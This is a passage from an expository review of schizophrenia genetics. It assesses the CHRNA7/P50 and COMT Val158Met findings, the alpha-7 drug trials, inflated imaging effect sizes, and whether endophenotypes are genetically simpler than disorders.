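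Freedman, Leonard and colleagues (2001), in *Linkage Disequilibrium for Schizophrenia at the Chromosome 15q13-14 Locus*, reviewed attempts to replicate the finding. Several groups, including one that studied Bantu families in southern Africa, reported positive results in the region, and two reported negative ones. All of these studies tested schizophrenia rather than P50, which few genetic studies had recorded. They therefore tested whether the region mattered for the illness, but could not show whether P50 was a better guide to the gene than the diagnosis, which was the more important claim for endophenotypes.

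### The promoter variants

Linkage only identifies a region, so the Denver group next looked for a fault in *CHRNA7* itself. A near-identical copy of part of the gene elsewhere on the chromosome complicated the search. The group found no variant in the gene's protein-coding part that was both common in patients and absent in other people.

Leonard and colleagues then studied the promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how much of the protein a cell makes. They found 12 single-letter changes, insertions or deletions in its core. These occurred 71 times in 195 patients (36%) and 47 times in 165 controls (28%), which was not a significant difference. They tested some of the variants in cultured cells, and six reduced the promoter's activity. These six were significantly more common in patients (P = 0.007), but the comparison was biased because most of the variants tested were already known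 to be more common in patients. The most common variant reduced activity by 20% and had an estimated relative risk of 2.39 for schizophrenia (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 5.32).

The association with P50 was much stronger. The ratio averaged 0.18 in controls without a promoter variant and 0.46 in those with at least one, and every control with a ratio above 0.50 carried a variant. If about three in ten of these controls were carriers, as in the full control sample, the variants would explain roughly a fifth of the variation in the ratio. That would be extraordinarily large for such an unreliable measure. An effect of that size should be easy to replicate in a few hundred people.

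Later reviews are much less definite. *The Human-Restricted Isoform of the α7 nAChR, CHRFAM7A* describes a direct association between *CHRNA7* and psychiatric disorders as controversial. *Genetic Determinants of Gating Functions* found consistent associations between P50 and *CHRFAM7A*, the hybrid gene that contains the partial copy of *CHRNA7*. Leonard and colleagues had reported that five of 118 patients and none of 59 controls lacked both copies of this hybrid gene. But if the loss had no connection with the illness, all five cases would still fall among the patients about 13% of the time.

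### Nicotine, mice and post-mortem brains

The biological evidence for the alpha-7 receptor was better than the evidence for any single variant. Nicotine temporarily restores normal gating in patients. *Translational utility of rodent hippocampal auditory gating in schizophrenia research* reports that 70% to 80% of patients smoke, compared with 20% to 30% of the general population. Many researchers suspected that patients smoked to treat themselves. Patients might also smoke because they have little else to do, or because nicotine counteracts some effects of their medication.

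Nicotine acts on several kinds of receptor, so researchers needed animal studies to isolate the role of alpha-7. Drugs that block alpha-7 disrupt gating in rodents. DBA/2 laboratory mice have about half as many of these receptors as most other strains and do not suppress their response to a second sound. Both nicotine and DMXB-A, a compound that activates alpha-7 more selectively, restore normal suppression in these mice.

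Leonard and colleagues also reported that the activity of *CHRNA7* was about 50% lower in the hippocampus of people who had died with schizophrenia, and two other groups found reductions in other brain regions. Years of illness or medication could have caused these reductions. Even so, the similarity between the mice and the patients was a good reason to try a drug. The experiments show that alpha-7 receptors can affect gating, but not that poor gating causes any symptom of schizophrenia.

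### What later genetics found

Genome-wide studies of schizophrenia have not confirmed the large effects that Leonard and colleagues reported. *CHRNA7* was not in any of the 108 regions that an international consortium identified in 2014. One of those regions contained a cluster of genes for other nicotinic receptor subunits, far from *CHRNA7* on the same chromosome. Variants in that cluster also affect how much people smoke, so its association with schizophrenia may provide little evidence about gating. By 2022 Trubetskoy and colleagues had studied 76,755 patients and 243,649 controls and identified 342 common risk variants, according to *Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor Dysfunction in Addiction*.

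A study of that size would easily have detected a common variant that doubled the risk of schizophrenia, as long as one of its markers tracked the variant. The partial copy of *CHRNA7* makes some of the gene hard to study, because laboratories can confuse the two. But Leonard and colleagues showed that the promoter lies outside the duplicated part, so this problem cannot explain why no strong signal has appeared there. Common variants in *CHRNA7* could still have small effects, like those of hundreds of other variants.

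A rare deletion at 15q13.3 adds to the evidence for *CHRNA7*. Carriers lack a stretch of one copy of chromosome 15 that includes the gene, and they have a much higher risk of schizophrenia. With only one copy of the gene, they should make less of the receptor, which fits the evidence from mice and post-mortem brains.

But the deletion also removes several neighbouring genes. One of them, *OTUD7A*, affects how nerve cells form connections, and experiments in mice suggest that its loss accounts for some of the deletion's effects. Changes in this part of chromosome 15 are also associated with epilepsy, autism and intellectual disability, so losing *CHRNA7* may disturb the brain in general ways that have little to do with filtering sounds. And the deletion is far too rare to explain a gating deficit that the Denver group found in more than 85% of patients.

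### The drug trials

Drug companies developed several drugs that activate the alpha-7 receptor before the genetics was settled. They tested them mainly as a treatment for the cognitive problems of schizophrenia, which antipsychotics do little to improve. In most trials, patients took the new drug or a placebo along with their usual antipsychotic.

DMXB-A, also known as GTS-21, was the first of the alpha-7 drugs. The initial trial compared two doses with a placebo in the same 12 non-smoking patients, who took each for a single day. Both gating and cognition improved. A phase 2 trial then compared two doses with a placebo in 31 patients, who spent four weeks on each. Cognition did not improve significantly, although *Modulatory effects of α7 nAChRs on the immune system* notes improvements in two negative symptoms, poverty of speech and loss of pleasure. Negative symptoms are losses of normal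 speech, emotion or motivation.

The same thing happened with three other drugs. The results in the table come from *Physiologic Functions and Therapeutic Applications of α7 Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor* and *Pharmacological and Mechanistic Interventions for Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia*.

| Drug | Early trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| TC-5619 | Cognitive and negative symptoms improved (185 patients) | Neither improved (121 patients per group) |
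| ABT-126 | Cognitive test scores improved in non-smokers at 10 mg (P = 0.02) and 25 mg (P = 0.001) | Test scores did not improve at 50 mg or 75 mg |
| Encenicline | Small improvement in test scores at 0.27 mg; better ratings of everyday cognition at 0.9 mg | Two phase 3 trials missed their main endpoints for both cognition and daily functioning |

The encenicline programme was the most important test because it was the only one to reach phase 3, the large trials regulators rely on when deciding whether to approve a drug. The company stopped developing encenicline for schizophrenia in March 2016.

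The early results were weaker than they may look. In the phase 2 trial of encenicline, the lower dose improved the test scores and the higher dose improved the ratings, which is hard to explain biologically. Two doses and two outcomes gave four chances to find a benefit. The ABT-126 result came from the non-smokers in a trial that also enrolled smokers. Munafò and Flint had described the same pattern in candidate-gene research.

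*Cognitive Enhancers in Schizophrenia* pooled the alpha-7 trials published up to May 2019. Four trials with 414 patients showed no benefit in any area of cognition, while nine trials with 978 patients showed a small benefit for negative symptoms. Because the cognitive analysis was small, it could have missed a slight benefit, but it was very unlikely to have missed an improvement large enough for patients to notice.

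Researchers have since tried AVL-3288, which strengthens the alpha-7 receptor's response to the brain's own acetylcholine but does not activate the receptor by itself. In an early-stage trial, it had no significant effect on cognition or P50 suppression.

### Explanations for the failure

The simplest explanation is that the alpha-7 receptor was the wrong target. Poor gating may also be only a sign of risk, as in the liability-index model, but a trial can show this only if the drug improves gating. The first DMXB-A trial reported improvements in both gating and cognition, and the AVL-3288 trial found neither. Both results are compatible with mediation, although the first trial was too small and brief to be strong evidence. Nobody knows whether the drugs improved patients' gating in the large trials that failed. Those trials are good evidence against the drugs, but they don't test whether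 poor gating causes cognitive problems.

Even an improvement in gating would not prove that alpha-7 was responsible, because several of these drugs, including encenicline, also block a closely related serotonin receptor, 5-HT3. Patterson and colleagues list a small study of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug that blocks 5-HT3, in which eight patients had an average P50 ratio of 0.41 on the drug and 0.80 on a placebo. Tropisetron improved gating in non-smoking patients, but it both activates alpha-7 and blocks 5-HT3, and either action could explain the improvement. The same uncertainty applies to the small benefit for negative symptoms. TC-5619, which is selective for alpha-7, improved negative symptoms in its first trial, which seemed to show that alpha-7 was responsible, but the second trial did not confirm the result.

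Other researchers blame desensitization. Alpha-7 receptors stop responding soon after a drug activates them, so steady treatment might leave them less active than before. *Current Concepts and Treatments of Schizophrenia* suggests that desensitization may also weaken the effect of smoking on gating. It would explain why DMXB-A improved cognition in a trial that tested it on single days but not in one that lasted for weeks. But in an early trial of encenicline, the benefit was nearly the same after 21 days (0.34 standard deviations) as on the first day (0.37). AVL-3288, which should cause less desensitization than the other drugs, did not work either. Neither trial is large enough to rule the idea out.

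The trials may have used the wrong dose, since too little of a drug might not activate enough receptors and too much might desensitize them. This could explain why ABT-126 failed, because its later trial used higher doses than the first. The explanation is less convincing for TC-5619, because its second trial included 5 mg, a dose within the range used in the successful first trial. Brain scans can show how much of a drug reaches its receptor. *Characterizing the binding of TC-5619 and encenicline* describes such scans in pigs, but scans of patients in the trials would have been more useful.

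Smoking could hide a drug's benefit if patients already get enough nicotine from cigarettes. In *Smoking as a Common Modulator of Sensory Gating and Reward Learning*, smokers with schizophrenia tended to have better gating than non-smokers with schizophrenia, while in bipolar disorder smokers tended to have worse gating, though neither difference was significant by itself. The later trial of ABT-126 enrolled only non-smokers, and their cognitive scores did not improve, so smoking cannot explain that failure.

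A large placebo response is a harder explanation to assess. Patients do better on cognitive tests with practice, and regular contact with trial staff may help them too. Large improvements on placebo make a modest drug effect harder to detect. Yet the early trials also had placebo groups, and several reported a benefit from the drug. Testing the explanation would require comparing the placebo groups of the early and late trials, and checking whether the drugs did better at the clinics where placebo patients improved least.

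Finally, the animal experiments may have been a poor guide. *CHRFAM7A*, the hybrid gene, exists only in humans. At least in the laboratory, its protein can join with normal alpha-7 subunits and change how the receptor works. A drug that restores gating in mice might therefore do less in people. None of the trials in the table can test this explanation.

A decisive trial would select patients with poor gating, show that a drug improves it, and test whether cognition improves as well. Because the P50 ratio is unreliable, such a trial would need many more patients than it would with a perfect measure. If a drug improved true gating by half a standard deviation, a trial using a perfect measure would need about 63 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at P < 0.05. With a reliability of 0.36, the apparent improvement would shrink to 0.3 standard deviations, and the trial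 would need about 175 per group. Another problem is that many patients selected for a single high ratio would score closer to normal on the second test even without treatment.

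## COMT Val158Met and candidate-gene brain imaging

The Denver researchers started from a laboratory trait, P50 suppression, and looked for a gene, whereas research on the enzyme COMT started from a known gene variant and looked for its effects. Biochemists already knew of a common variant, Val158Met, that changes how active the enzyme is, and psychiatrists used cognitive tests and brain scans to find out what the variant does in people. Val158Met became one of the two variants that brain-imaging researchers studied most. Its effect on brain activity seemed far larger than its effect on any diagnosis, as supporters of endophenotypes had hoped.

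### The proposed mechanism

COMT breaks down dopamine after nerve cells release it. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, transporter proteins carry much of the released dopamine back into the cells, so COMT matters less there. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, has few of these transporters, so it depends more on COMT. COMT accounts for more than 60% of dopamine breakdown in the frontal cortex, according to *A Functional Polymorphism in the COMT Gene and Performance on a Test*.

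The two alleles differ by one DNA letter, which changes one building block of the enzyme from valine (Val) to methionine (Met). The Met form is unstable at body temperature and has about a quarter of the Val form's activity. People with one copy of each fall in between.

Egan, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of COMT Val108/158 Met genotype on frontal lobe function*, proposed that this difference slightly raises the risk of schizophrenia in people with the Val allele. Their account has five steps:

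1. The Val form breaks down dopamine faster.
2. Less dopamine therefore reaches the receptors on prefrontal cells.
3. With less dopamine, the cells' response to relevant information stands out less from their background activity.
4. The prefrontal cortex becomes less efficient at working memory, which is the ability to keep information in mind while using it.
5. Poor prefrontal function makes schizophrenia more likely.

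Biochemistry and animal research supported the first two steps well. The team's patent application, *Effect of COMT genotype on frontal lobe function* (Weinberger, Egan and colleagues, 2006), cites experiments on mice without the COMT gene. These mice had extra dopamine only in the prefrontal cortex and did better on a memory task. The last step assumes the mediational model, in which the trait helps cause the disorder.

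### The 2001 study

Egan and colleagues gave the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to 175 patients with schizophrenia, 219 of their unaffected siblings and 55 controls. In this test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The tester says only whether each choice is right or wrong, and changes the rule after ten correct choices in a row. Continuing to sort by the old rule counts as a perseverative error.

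Controls scored 49.4 on card sorting, siblings 45.2 and patients 37.6, on a scale where the population average is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and lower scores are worse. This is the gradient that Gottesman and Gould looked for in an endophenotype. The table gives the results for COMT, with details from the patent application.

| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Card sorting and number of Met alleles | 230 patients and controls | 4.1% of variance explained (P = 0.001) |
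| Card sorting and genotype | 219 siblings | Not significant |
| Card sorting, using a test within families | Sibling pairs | Not significant (P < 0.10) |
| Brain activity during a working memory task | Sibling groups of 16 and 11, and a group of patients | Most activity with two Val alleles, least with two Met alleles |
| Allele passed to a child with schizophrenia | 104 sets of parents and child | Val 75 times, Met 51 times (P = 0.03) |
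| Frequency of the Val allele | 175 patients, 55 controls | 60% and 54% (P = 0.34) |

An effect of 4.1% would be very large by current standards, about four times that of the nicotine-receptor variant on smoking. It fell to 2.4% after adjustment for diagnosis, age, sex and education. The result in siblings is another reason for doubt, because a sample of 219 would have had about an 85% chance of detecting the effect if the variant explained 4.1% of the variance in them too. Weinberger and colleagues suggested that healthy siblings with two Val alleles may have other genes that protect them. This is possible, but the study could not test it.

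During the brain scans, the siblings did a "2-back" task, which required remembering what they had seen two steps earlier. Accuracy was similar for all three genotypes, so the researchers interpreted the extra prefrontal activity in people with two Val alleles as inefficiency: their brains seemed to work harder for the same result. The researchers had predicted this pattern and saw it in three groups, but the groups were very small. The smaller group of siblings had three people with two Val alleles, five with one of each and three with two Met alleles. In the larger group, the signal in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the area of most interest, had a Z score of 2.55. Chance alone would produce a score that high at about one in 200 of the many thousands of points in a brain scan.

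The evidence on schizophrenia itself was weak, as the researchers acknowledged. They found a link in families but not when they compared patients with controls, and a P-value of 0.03 is far above the threshold that genome-wide studies later adopted.

### What happened when researchers pooled the studies

Other groups soon tested the variant, and the evidence linking it to schizophrenia weakened. *Association Between a Functional Catechol O-Methyltransferase Gene Polymorphism and Schizophrenia*, an early meta-analysis, found no association in case-control studies and only modest evidence from family studies that the Val allele raises risk. Munafò, Bowes and colleagues (2005), in *Lack of association of the COMT (Val158/108 Met) gene and schizophrenia*, added newer case-control studies and again found no association.

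Under the endophenotype argument, a variant could have a clear effect on cognition and an effect on schizophrenia too small to detect. But *Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive Effects of the Catechol-O-Methyltransferase Gene Val158/108Met Polymorphism* (Barnett and colleagues, 2008) found little effect on cognition either. It pooled results for six measures, including the card-sorting test, and found evidence of an association only with IQ, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. On the n-back task, a version of which Egan's group had used in the scanner, the estimated effects were in opposite directions in patients (0.40) and other people (−0.27). Barnett and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and later studies reported smaller effects than earlier ones.

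The IQ result does not fit the original account well. In 2001 the variant seemed to affect card sorting but not IQ, and the researchers took this to mean that it acted specifically on prefrontal functions. The effect on IQ is also very small. If 0.06 is the difference between people with two Val alleles and people with two Met alleles, the variant explains about 0.05% of the variance in IQ, and a study would need more than 17,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

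In *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT*, Mier, Kirsch and Meyer-Lindenberg (2009) pooled brain-imaging results and found that the genotype had an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations on prefrontal activation, with no evidence of publication bias. The direction of the effect depended on the task. Met carriers seemed to have the advantage in tasks that required planning or working memory, and Val carriers in tasks that involved emotion.

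Supporters of imaging genetics, which studies how genetic variants relate to brain scans, explained the contrast by arguing that brain activity is closer to the gene than test performance is, and that people may compensate for an inefficient prefrontal cortex by trying harder or using another strategy. The variant could then have a large effect on brain scans and almost none on test scores.

But the size of the imaging effect makes this hard to believe. Between two equal groups, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations amounts to about 12% of the variance. If the scans had a reliability of 0.30, which some functional MRI tasks do not reach, one variant would have to explain about 40% of the variation in people's true prefrontal activity. Nothing else known about brain genetics suggests that a common variant can explain that much.

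### How small studies produce large effects

Small samples can produce an average like this even when the true effect is close to zero. Suppose researchers scan 16 people, the size of the larger sibling group, and correlate brain activity with the number of Met alleles. The correlation must exceed about 0.50 to reach P < 0.05, so any significant result will appear to explain at least a quarter of the variance. If the variant really explains 0.5%, the study will either miss the effect or exaggerate it at least fiftyfold.

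The number of brain regions makes the problem worse. If a study compares two groups of 15 people at 20 independent places in the prefrontal cortex, and the variant affects none of them, the largest difference in the predicted direction will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations. Another team that also reports its largest difference will find it somewhere else in the prefrontal cortex, and may reasonably regard this as a replication. A meta-analysis that takes the largest difference from each study will also arrive at about 0.7, because pooling reduces random errors that cancel out, and these errors are all upwards.

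Selective publication adds to this. With 15 people per group, a difference has to be about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant at a single location. If journals accept only significant results, all the published studies of that size will report effects at least that large. Nearly all the studies are small, and *The Effects of The COMT val108/158met Polymorphism on BOLD Activation* describes 50 volunteers as "a large cohort". The usual tests for publication bias may therefore miss the problem, because they mostly check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and there are few big ones to compare.

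This calculation shows that inflation could account for the figure of 0.73, not that it did. Defenders' one good reply was that standard imaging statistics did not produce too many false positives when researchers shuffled the genotypes at random or tested variants that were unlikely to affect cognition. But this result applies only to studies that correct for all the brain locations and analyses they tried. It also does not rule out exaggeration, because even a real effect will look too large if researchers report it only when it passes a strict threshold.

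Later results look more like noise than a large, stable effect. *Lack of Meta-Analytic Evidence for an Impact of COMT Val158Met Genotype* (Nickl-Jockschat, Janouschek and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of working memory and did not confirm an effect on brain activation. In one group of older people, two areas on the left side of the brain were more active in Met carriers than in people with two Val alleles, the reverse of the 2001 pattern. Among 64 patients with bipolar disorder, those with two Val alleles had less prefrontal activity than those with one. Age, sex or illness might explain these reversals, but researchers who allow the effect to change direction between groups have many more ways to find one by chance. *The influence of COMT rs4680 on functional connectivity in healthy adults* (2020) reviewed 35 studies of how activity in different brain regions varies together and found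 them highly heterogeneous.

Small samples are a problem well beyond genetics. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) used scans of about 50,000 people to measure how strongly brain features correlate with cognition and mental health. Even among the strongest 1% of correlations, most were not far above 0.06. A typical brain-imaging study had about 25 people, but an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 at P < 0.05 requires about 2,200, even before correcting for the number of regions.

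Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that models combining information from the whole brain can give replicable results with a few hundred people, as long as researchers test the models on a separate group of people. Marek's group answered that samples of that size are enough only for the strongest associations. Other researchers pointed out that experiments comparing the same person under different conditions can work with far fewer people. That is a fair limit on Marek and colleagues' conclusion, but COMT imaging cannot compare genotypes this way because each person has only one. Marek and colleagues did not study single genes, so a variant could in principle have a stronger link with brain activity than behaviour does, but researchers would still need large samples to establish this.

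### The large tests of candidate genes

By 2014 geneticists had enough data to test COMT and other candidate genes properly. *Evaluating Historical Candidate Genes for Schizophrenia* (Farrell, Werge and colleagues, 2015) compared earlier research on 25 genes that had been prominent before genome-wide studies with a genome-wide study of more than 34,000 patients. The large study gave no support for an association with 21 of the genes, including COMT. The other four were *DRD2*, *GRM3*, *NOTCH4* and *TNF*, all of which the pooled candidate-gene studies had missed. *NOTCH4* and *TNF* lie in a region of chromosome 6 where so many variants are inherited together that the signal may come from other genes.

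Low statistical power explains most of this record. Farrell and colleagues calculated that a study of 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls has a 0.03% chance of detecting, at the genome-wide threshold, an allele that multiplies risk by 1.15, which is a large effect for a common variant in schizophrenia. Real associations should also become clearer as samples grow. The P-value of the strongest common-variant signal in schizophrenia fell from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in 2009 to 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ in 2014, while the evidence for COMT weakened as more studies appeared.

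The genome-wide results also make it possible to test the 2001 account as a whole. The patients in that study scored 1.18 standard deviations below controls on card sorting. In Falconer's model, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between card sorting and liability to schizophrenia (1.18 ÷ 2.67). A variant that explains 4.1% of the variance in card sorting has a correlation of about 0.20 with it. If the prefrontal problem behind poor card sorting caused the whole association with the illness, the variant's correlation with liability would be

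0.20 × 0.44 ≈ 0.09

and each Val allele would multiply the risk of schizophrenia by about 1.4. The 2014 study was almost certain to detect any common allele that multiplied risk by more than 1.15, and it did not detect this one. So either the variant affects prefrontal function much less than Egan and colleagues estimated, or poor prefrontal function contributes much less to schizophrenia. With an effect on card sorting as small as the one Barnett and colleagues found for IQ, the same calculation gives a multiplier of only 1.04, which the study could easily have missed. COMT may therefore still have a tiny effect on risk. Farrell and colleagues were careful not to exclude any of the 25 genes completely.

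As a group, the most-studied candidate genes were no more strongly associated with schizophrenia than sets of other genes. Geneticists included all the variants in the candidate genes in this comparison, in case earlier researchers had chosen the right genes but the wrong variants. A few candidate genes did show significant associations, but many genes that nobody had proposed as candidates showed stronger ones.

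Candidate genes for depression did no better. Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, tested 18 of them in samples ranging from about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence that the commonly studied variants affect depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. As a group, the candidate genes were again no more associated with depression than other genes.

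A rare deletion on chromosome 22 shows how hard it is to infer the causes of schizophrenia from what COMT does. The deletion removes one copy of the gene and greatly increases the risk of schizophrenia, so some researchers had considered COMT a promising candidate. But people with only one copy should make less of the enzyme and have more prefrontal dopamine, which should protect them according to the 2001 account. The deletion also removes dozens of other genes, and these may be responsible for the risk.

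### The case for studying mechanisms

Goldman, Weinberger and colleagues (2008), in *The Role of COMT Val158Met in Cognition*, objected to Barnett and colleagues' conclusion, calling it an example of the shortcomings of "a purely statistical evaluation". Three of the four had worked on the 2001 study. The group thought that COMT research had gone beyond counting associations and reached the underlying biology. Some of that biology is undisputed, namely that the Val and Met forms of the enzyme differ in activity and that COMT breaks down prefrontal dopamine.

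The disagreement is over whether such biological knowledge can make up for weak statistical evidence further along the chain. Farrell and colleagues argued that it can't. Depending on the criteria, between a third and two thirds of human genes are of some interest to neuroscientists, so a variant that reaches a low P-value by chance will often lie near a gene with a plausible story. Their example was *AKT1*, another candidate gene, which a 2004 paper supported with extensive biological and mouse data. But the paper's genetic evidence was a P-value of 0.05, with no correction for testing five variants and no replication. Farrell and colleagues added that a good biological story cannot show that a gene is a true schizophrenia gene, since nobody knows what biology such a gene should have.

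This argument is convincing for claims about the causes of schizophrenia, but defenders also had another purpose. Gottesman and Gould wanted endophenotypes to help find unknown genes. Many imaging researchers instead began with a known variant and asked what it does to cells, brain circuits and behaviour. For that purpose, a trait does not need simpler genetics than the disorder. Researchers might still learn how dopamine affects working memory from a variant with no detectable effect on schizophrenia, much as they do from a drug.

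This is a reasonable aim, and it meets the objection that COMT never turned out to be an important schizophrenia gene, but not the objection about sample size. Studying a variant can show how the brain works only if the variant really affects the brain, and finding out where and in which direction it acts requires even better data than finding out whether it acts at all.

Drugs that block COMT offer a more direct test. Weinberger and colleagues proposed using the variant to predict who would think more clearly on such a drug. People with two Val alleles are expected to benefit most because they should have the least prefrontal dopamine. Researchers can give the same person the drug on one day and a placebo on another, which removes the stable differences between people that make genetic comparisons noisy. They would still need a fair number of people with each genotype to show that the benefit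 depends on genotype.

Researchers still use the mechanism as an explanation. *Common Genomic and Proteomic Alterations Related to Disturbed Neural Oscillatory Activity*, a 2025 review, links low dopamine in people with two Val alleles to weaker signalling by NMDA receptors, which help nerve cells strengthen their connections. It also links the variant to differences in the rhythms of the brain's electrical activity. One study in the review found more schizophrenia-like personality traits in people with two Val alleles and in people with two Met alleles than in those with one of each. That would fit the idea that both too little and too much dopamine are harmful. But a theory in which either allele can be harmful is harder to refute, so it needs stronger evidence than the simpler version did.

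Large imaging studies have mostly stopped relying on one variant at a time. For example, Chou and colleagues used polygenic scores in their 2026 comparison of brain scans, which included about 75 times as many people as the 2001 study.

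## Are endophenotypes genetically simpler than the disorders?

Gottesman and Gould called endophenotypes "simpler clues to genetic underpinnings than the disease syndrome itself". The disappointing results for COMT cannot settle that claim, because they concern only one gene. Genome-wide studies can come closer to settling it because they use the same methods for laboratory traits and for disorders.

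### Fewer variants or larger effects

"Simpler" combines two claims. One is that fewer variants affect an endophenotype, so its polygenicity is lower. The other is that those variants have larger effects, so a smaller study can find them. Holland, Frei and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond SNP heritability*, call this second property discoverability, and measure it by how widely the effects of a trait's variants are spread around zero. Heritability from common variants is proportional to polygenicity multiplied by discoverability, which gives a simple rule:

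average share of variance per variant = heritability from common variants ÷ number of variants

A laboratory trait can involve fewer variants than a disorder without each variant having a larger effect, if the trait is less heritable. If 3,000 common variants account for 30% of the variance in liability to a disorder, each explains 0.01% on average. A laboratory trait with 1,000 variants and a heritability of 10% has a third as many variants, but each also explains 0.01% on average, so they are just as hard to find.

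It was reasonable to hope that fewer variants would affect endophenotypes than disorders, because the number varies greatly between traits. Holland and colleagues estimated that the share of common variants affecting a trait ranged from about 2 in 100,000 to 4 in 1,000 across the traits they studied, or from about 220 to 44,000 of the 11 million variants in their reference list.

### How many people a study needs

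The size of the effects determines how large a genome-wide study must be. If a variant explains a share q² of a trait's variance, and N people take part, the expected test statistic is

z = √[ N × q² / (1 − q²) ]

A result passes the genome-wide threshold when z exceeds 5.45. To pass it 80% of the time, the expected value has to be 0.84 higher, or 6.29, and 6.29 squared is 39.6. When q² is small, this gives

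N ≈ 39.6 / q²

A variant that explains 1% of the variance therefore requires about 4,000 people, and one that explains 0.1% requires about 40,000.

Diagnoses seem less informative than laboratory measures because they sort people into only two groups, while a laboratory measure ranks them all. *ENIGMA and the individual*, a review of a large brain-imaging consortium's work, gives this as one reason researchers expected brain scans to be an efficient way to find genes. The argument is correct for a random sample of the population. If 1% of people have the disorder, nearly everyone in the sample is a healthy control, and the diagnoses provide only about 7% of the information that measuring liability directly would.

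But researchers do not study rare disorders in random samples. They recruit patients deliberately, often about as many as controls. In Falconer's model, patients with a disorder that affects 1% of people have an average liability 2.67 standard deviations above the population mean, and everyone else averages 0.03 below it, so the gap between the groups is 2.69. With equal groups, the information per person, relative to measuring liability in a random sample, is

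2.69² / 4 ≈ 1.8

A case-control study of a rare disorder is therefore nearly twice as informative as a random sample of the same size in which researchers could measure liability directly. The table shows the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detection.

| Share of variance explained by the variant | Laboratory trait, random sample | Disorder affecting 1% of people, equal numbers of patients and controls |
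|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 220,000 |

For an endophenotype to do as well as the diagnosis, each variant must explain 1.8 times as much of the variance in the endophenotype as of the variance in liability. This ratio must be higher if the laboratory measure is less reliable than the diagnosis, but it can be lower for common disorders, whose patients are less extreme. If a disorder affects 15% of people, a case-control study provides only about 0.84 times the information of a random sample measured on liability, so an endophenotype has a better chance of being useful for depression than for schizophrenia.

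Researchers could also select people with extreme scores on an endophenotype, but they would first have to test a large population to find them, whereas clinics have already identified people with a diagnosis. *Endophenotypes in psychiatric disease* (Iacono, 2018) notes that diagnoses are a routine part of treatment and add no cost, while laboratory measures need skilled staff, expensive equipment and long sessions that may put participants off. If genetic variants have about the same size of effect on endophenotypes as on disorders, geneticists would need equally large samples to study either, and the endophenotype samples would be much harder to collect.

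### The dispute of 2006 and 2007

In *The endophenotype concept in psychiatric genetics*, Flint and Munafò (2007) were among the first to test the assumption that genetic effects on endophenotypes are larger. They meta-analysed genetic association studies of endophenotypes and found effects no larger than those reported for other kinds of trait. Their article appeared online in September 2006, before geneticists had large genome-wide studies of psychiatric disorders for comparison.

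Most association studies of that time tested candidate genes, and small candidate-gene studies tend to exaggerate effects. That bias should have helped the case for endophenotypes, which makes the result more persuasive. But studies of other traits had the same bias, so the comparison could not show the true size of either set of effects.

Flint and Munafò also reviewed research on model organisms, the species that geneticists breed for experiments. Researchers can measure traits much closer to the underlying biology in these species than they usually can in people. If closeness to biology made genetic effects larger, larger effects should have appeared in this research, but Flint and Munafò found no support for that pattern. They allowed that endophenotypes might be more reliable than diagnoses, but warned researchers not to assume that endophenotypes would also be genetically simpler.

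A year later, Goldman and Ducci (2007) reached the opposite conclusion in *Deconstruction of Vulnerability to Complex Diseases*. The first genome-wide studies of common diseases, including bipolar disorder, had just appeared. Goldman and Ducci found that variants known to influence intermediate phenotypes relevant to psychiatry tended to have larger effects than the variants found in those studies. They also pointed out that researchers had found several of the variants for intermediate phenotypes without a genome-wide search, while the genome-wide studies had found few variants with large effects on disease.

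They were right about disease, but the comparison was uneven. The disease effects came from very large samples, which give fairly accurate estimates, while research on intermediate phenotypes mostly relied on small samples. Goldman and Ducci tried to address this by using only replicated findings, but the COMT research shows that replication was a weak safeguard at the time.

### The Minnesota study

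A fairer test required a large sample, many endophenotypes and a plan of analysis fixed in advance. Iacono and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota carried one out with more than 4,900 twins and members of their families. They did not select participants for illness or health, and the sample was broadly representative of the state's population. From five laboratory procedures, they derived 17 endophenotypes:

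- the brain's electrical activity at rest
- its response to rare images, including the P300
- errors in the antisaccade task
- how far emotional pictures change the startle reflex
- changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which reflect arousal

The researchers ran the same analyses on all 17 endophenotypes and published the results together in 2014, so they could not report only the successes. They looked for common and rare variants across the genome and tested candidate genes that earlier studies had proposed.

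None of the earlier findings held up. The strongest effect overall was on antisaccade errors, and it explained less than 1% of the variance. Iacono considered even this estimate "undoubtedly inflated". The best signal for the P300, one of the most studied endophenotypes in psychiatry, would have required more than 20,000 people to reach genome-wide significance. By the formula above, that signal explained at most about 0.2% of the variance.

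The team also estimated heritability directly from DNA. Unrelated people with similar scores had more variants in common than people with different scores, so the common variants in the study clearly affected these traits. Munafò and Flint took this as evidence that a very large number of variants each had a very small effect, and thought the study had failed to identify them individually because its sample was too small.

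The study can rule out large effects more confidently than small ones. If its participants had all been unrelated, it would have had about a 94% chance of detecting a variant that explained 1% of the variance, but only about a 1% chance of detecting one that explained 0.2%. For a candidate gene chosen in advance, where the threshold is P < 0.05, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explained as little as 0.16%. Relatives add less information than unrelated people, so the true chances were somewhat lower. Even so, the study would very probably have detected common variants with effects of several per cent, such as earlier researchers had reported.

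But the Minnesota study was too small to compare endophenotypes with disorders. A schizophrenia variant that occurs on half of all chromosomes and multiplies risk by 1.15 explains about 0.14% of the variance in liability, which geneticists consider a large effect. Even if variants had effects twice that large on an endophenotype, the study would have missed most of them.

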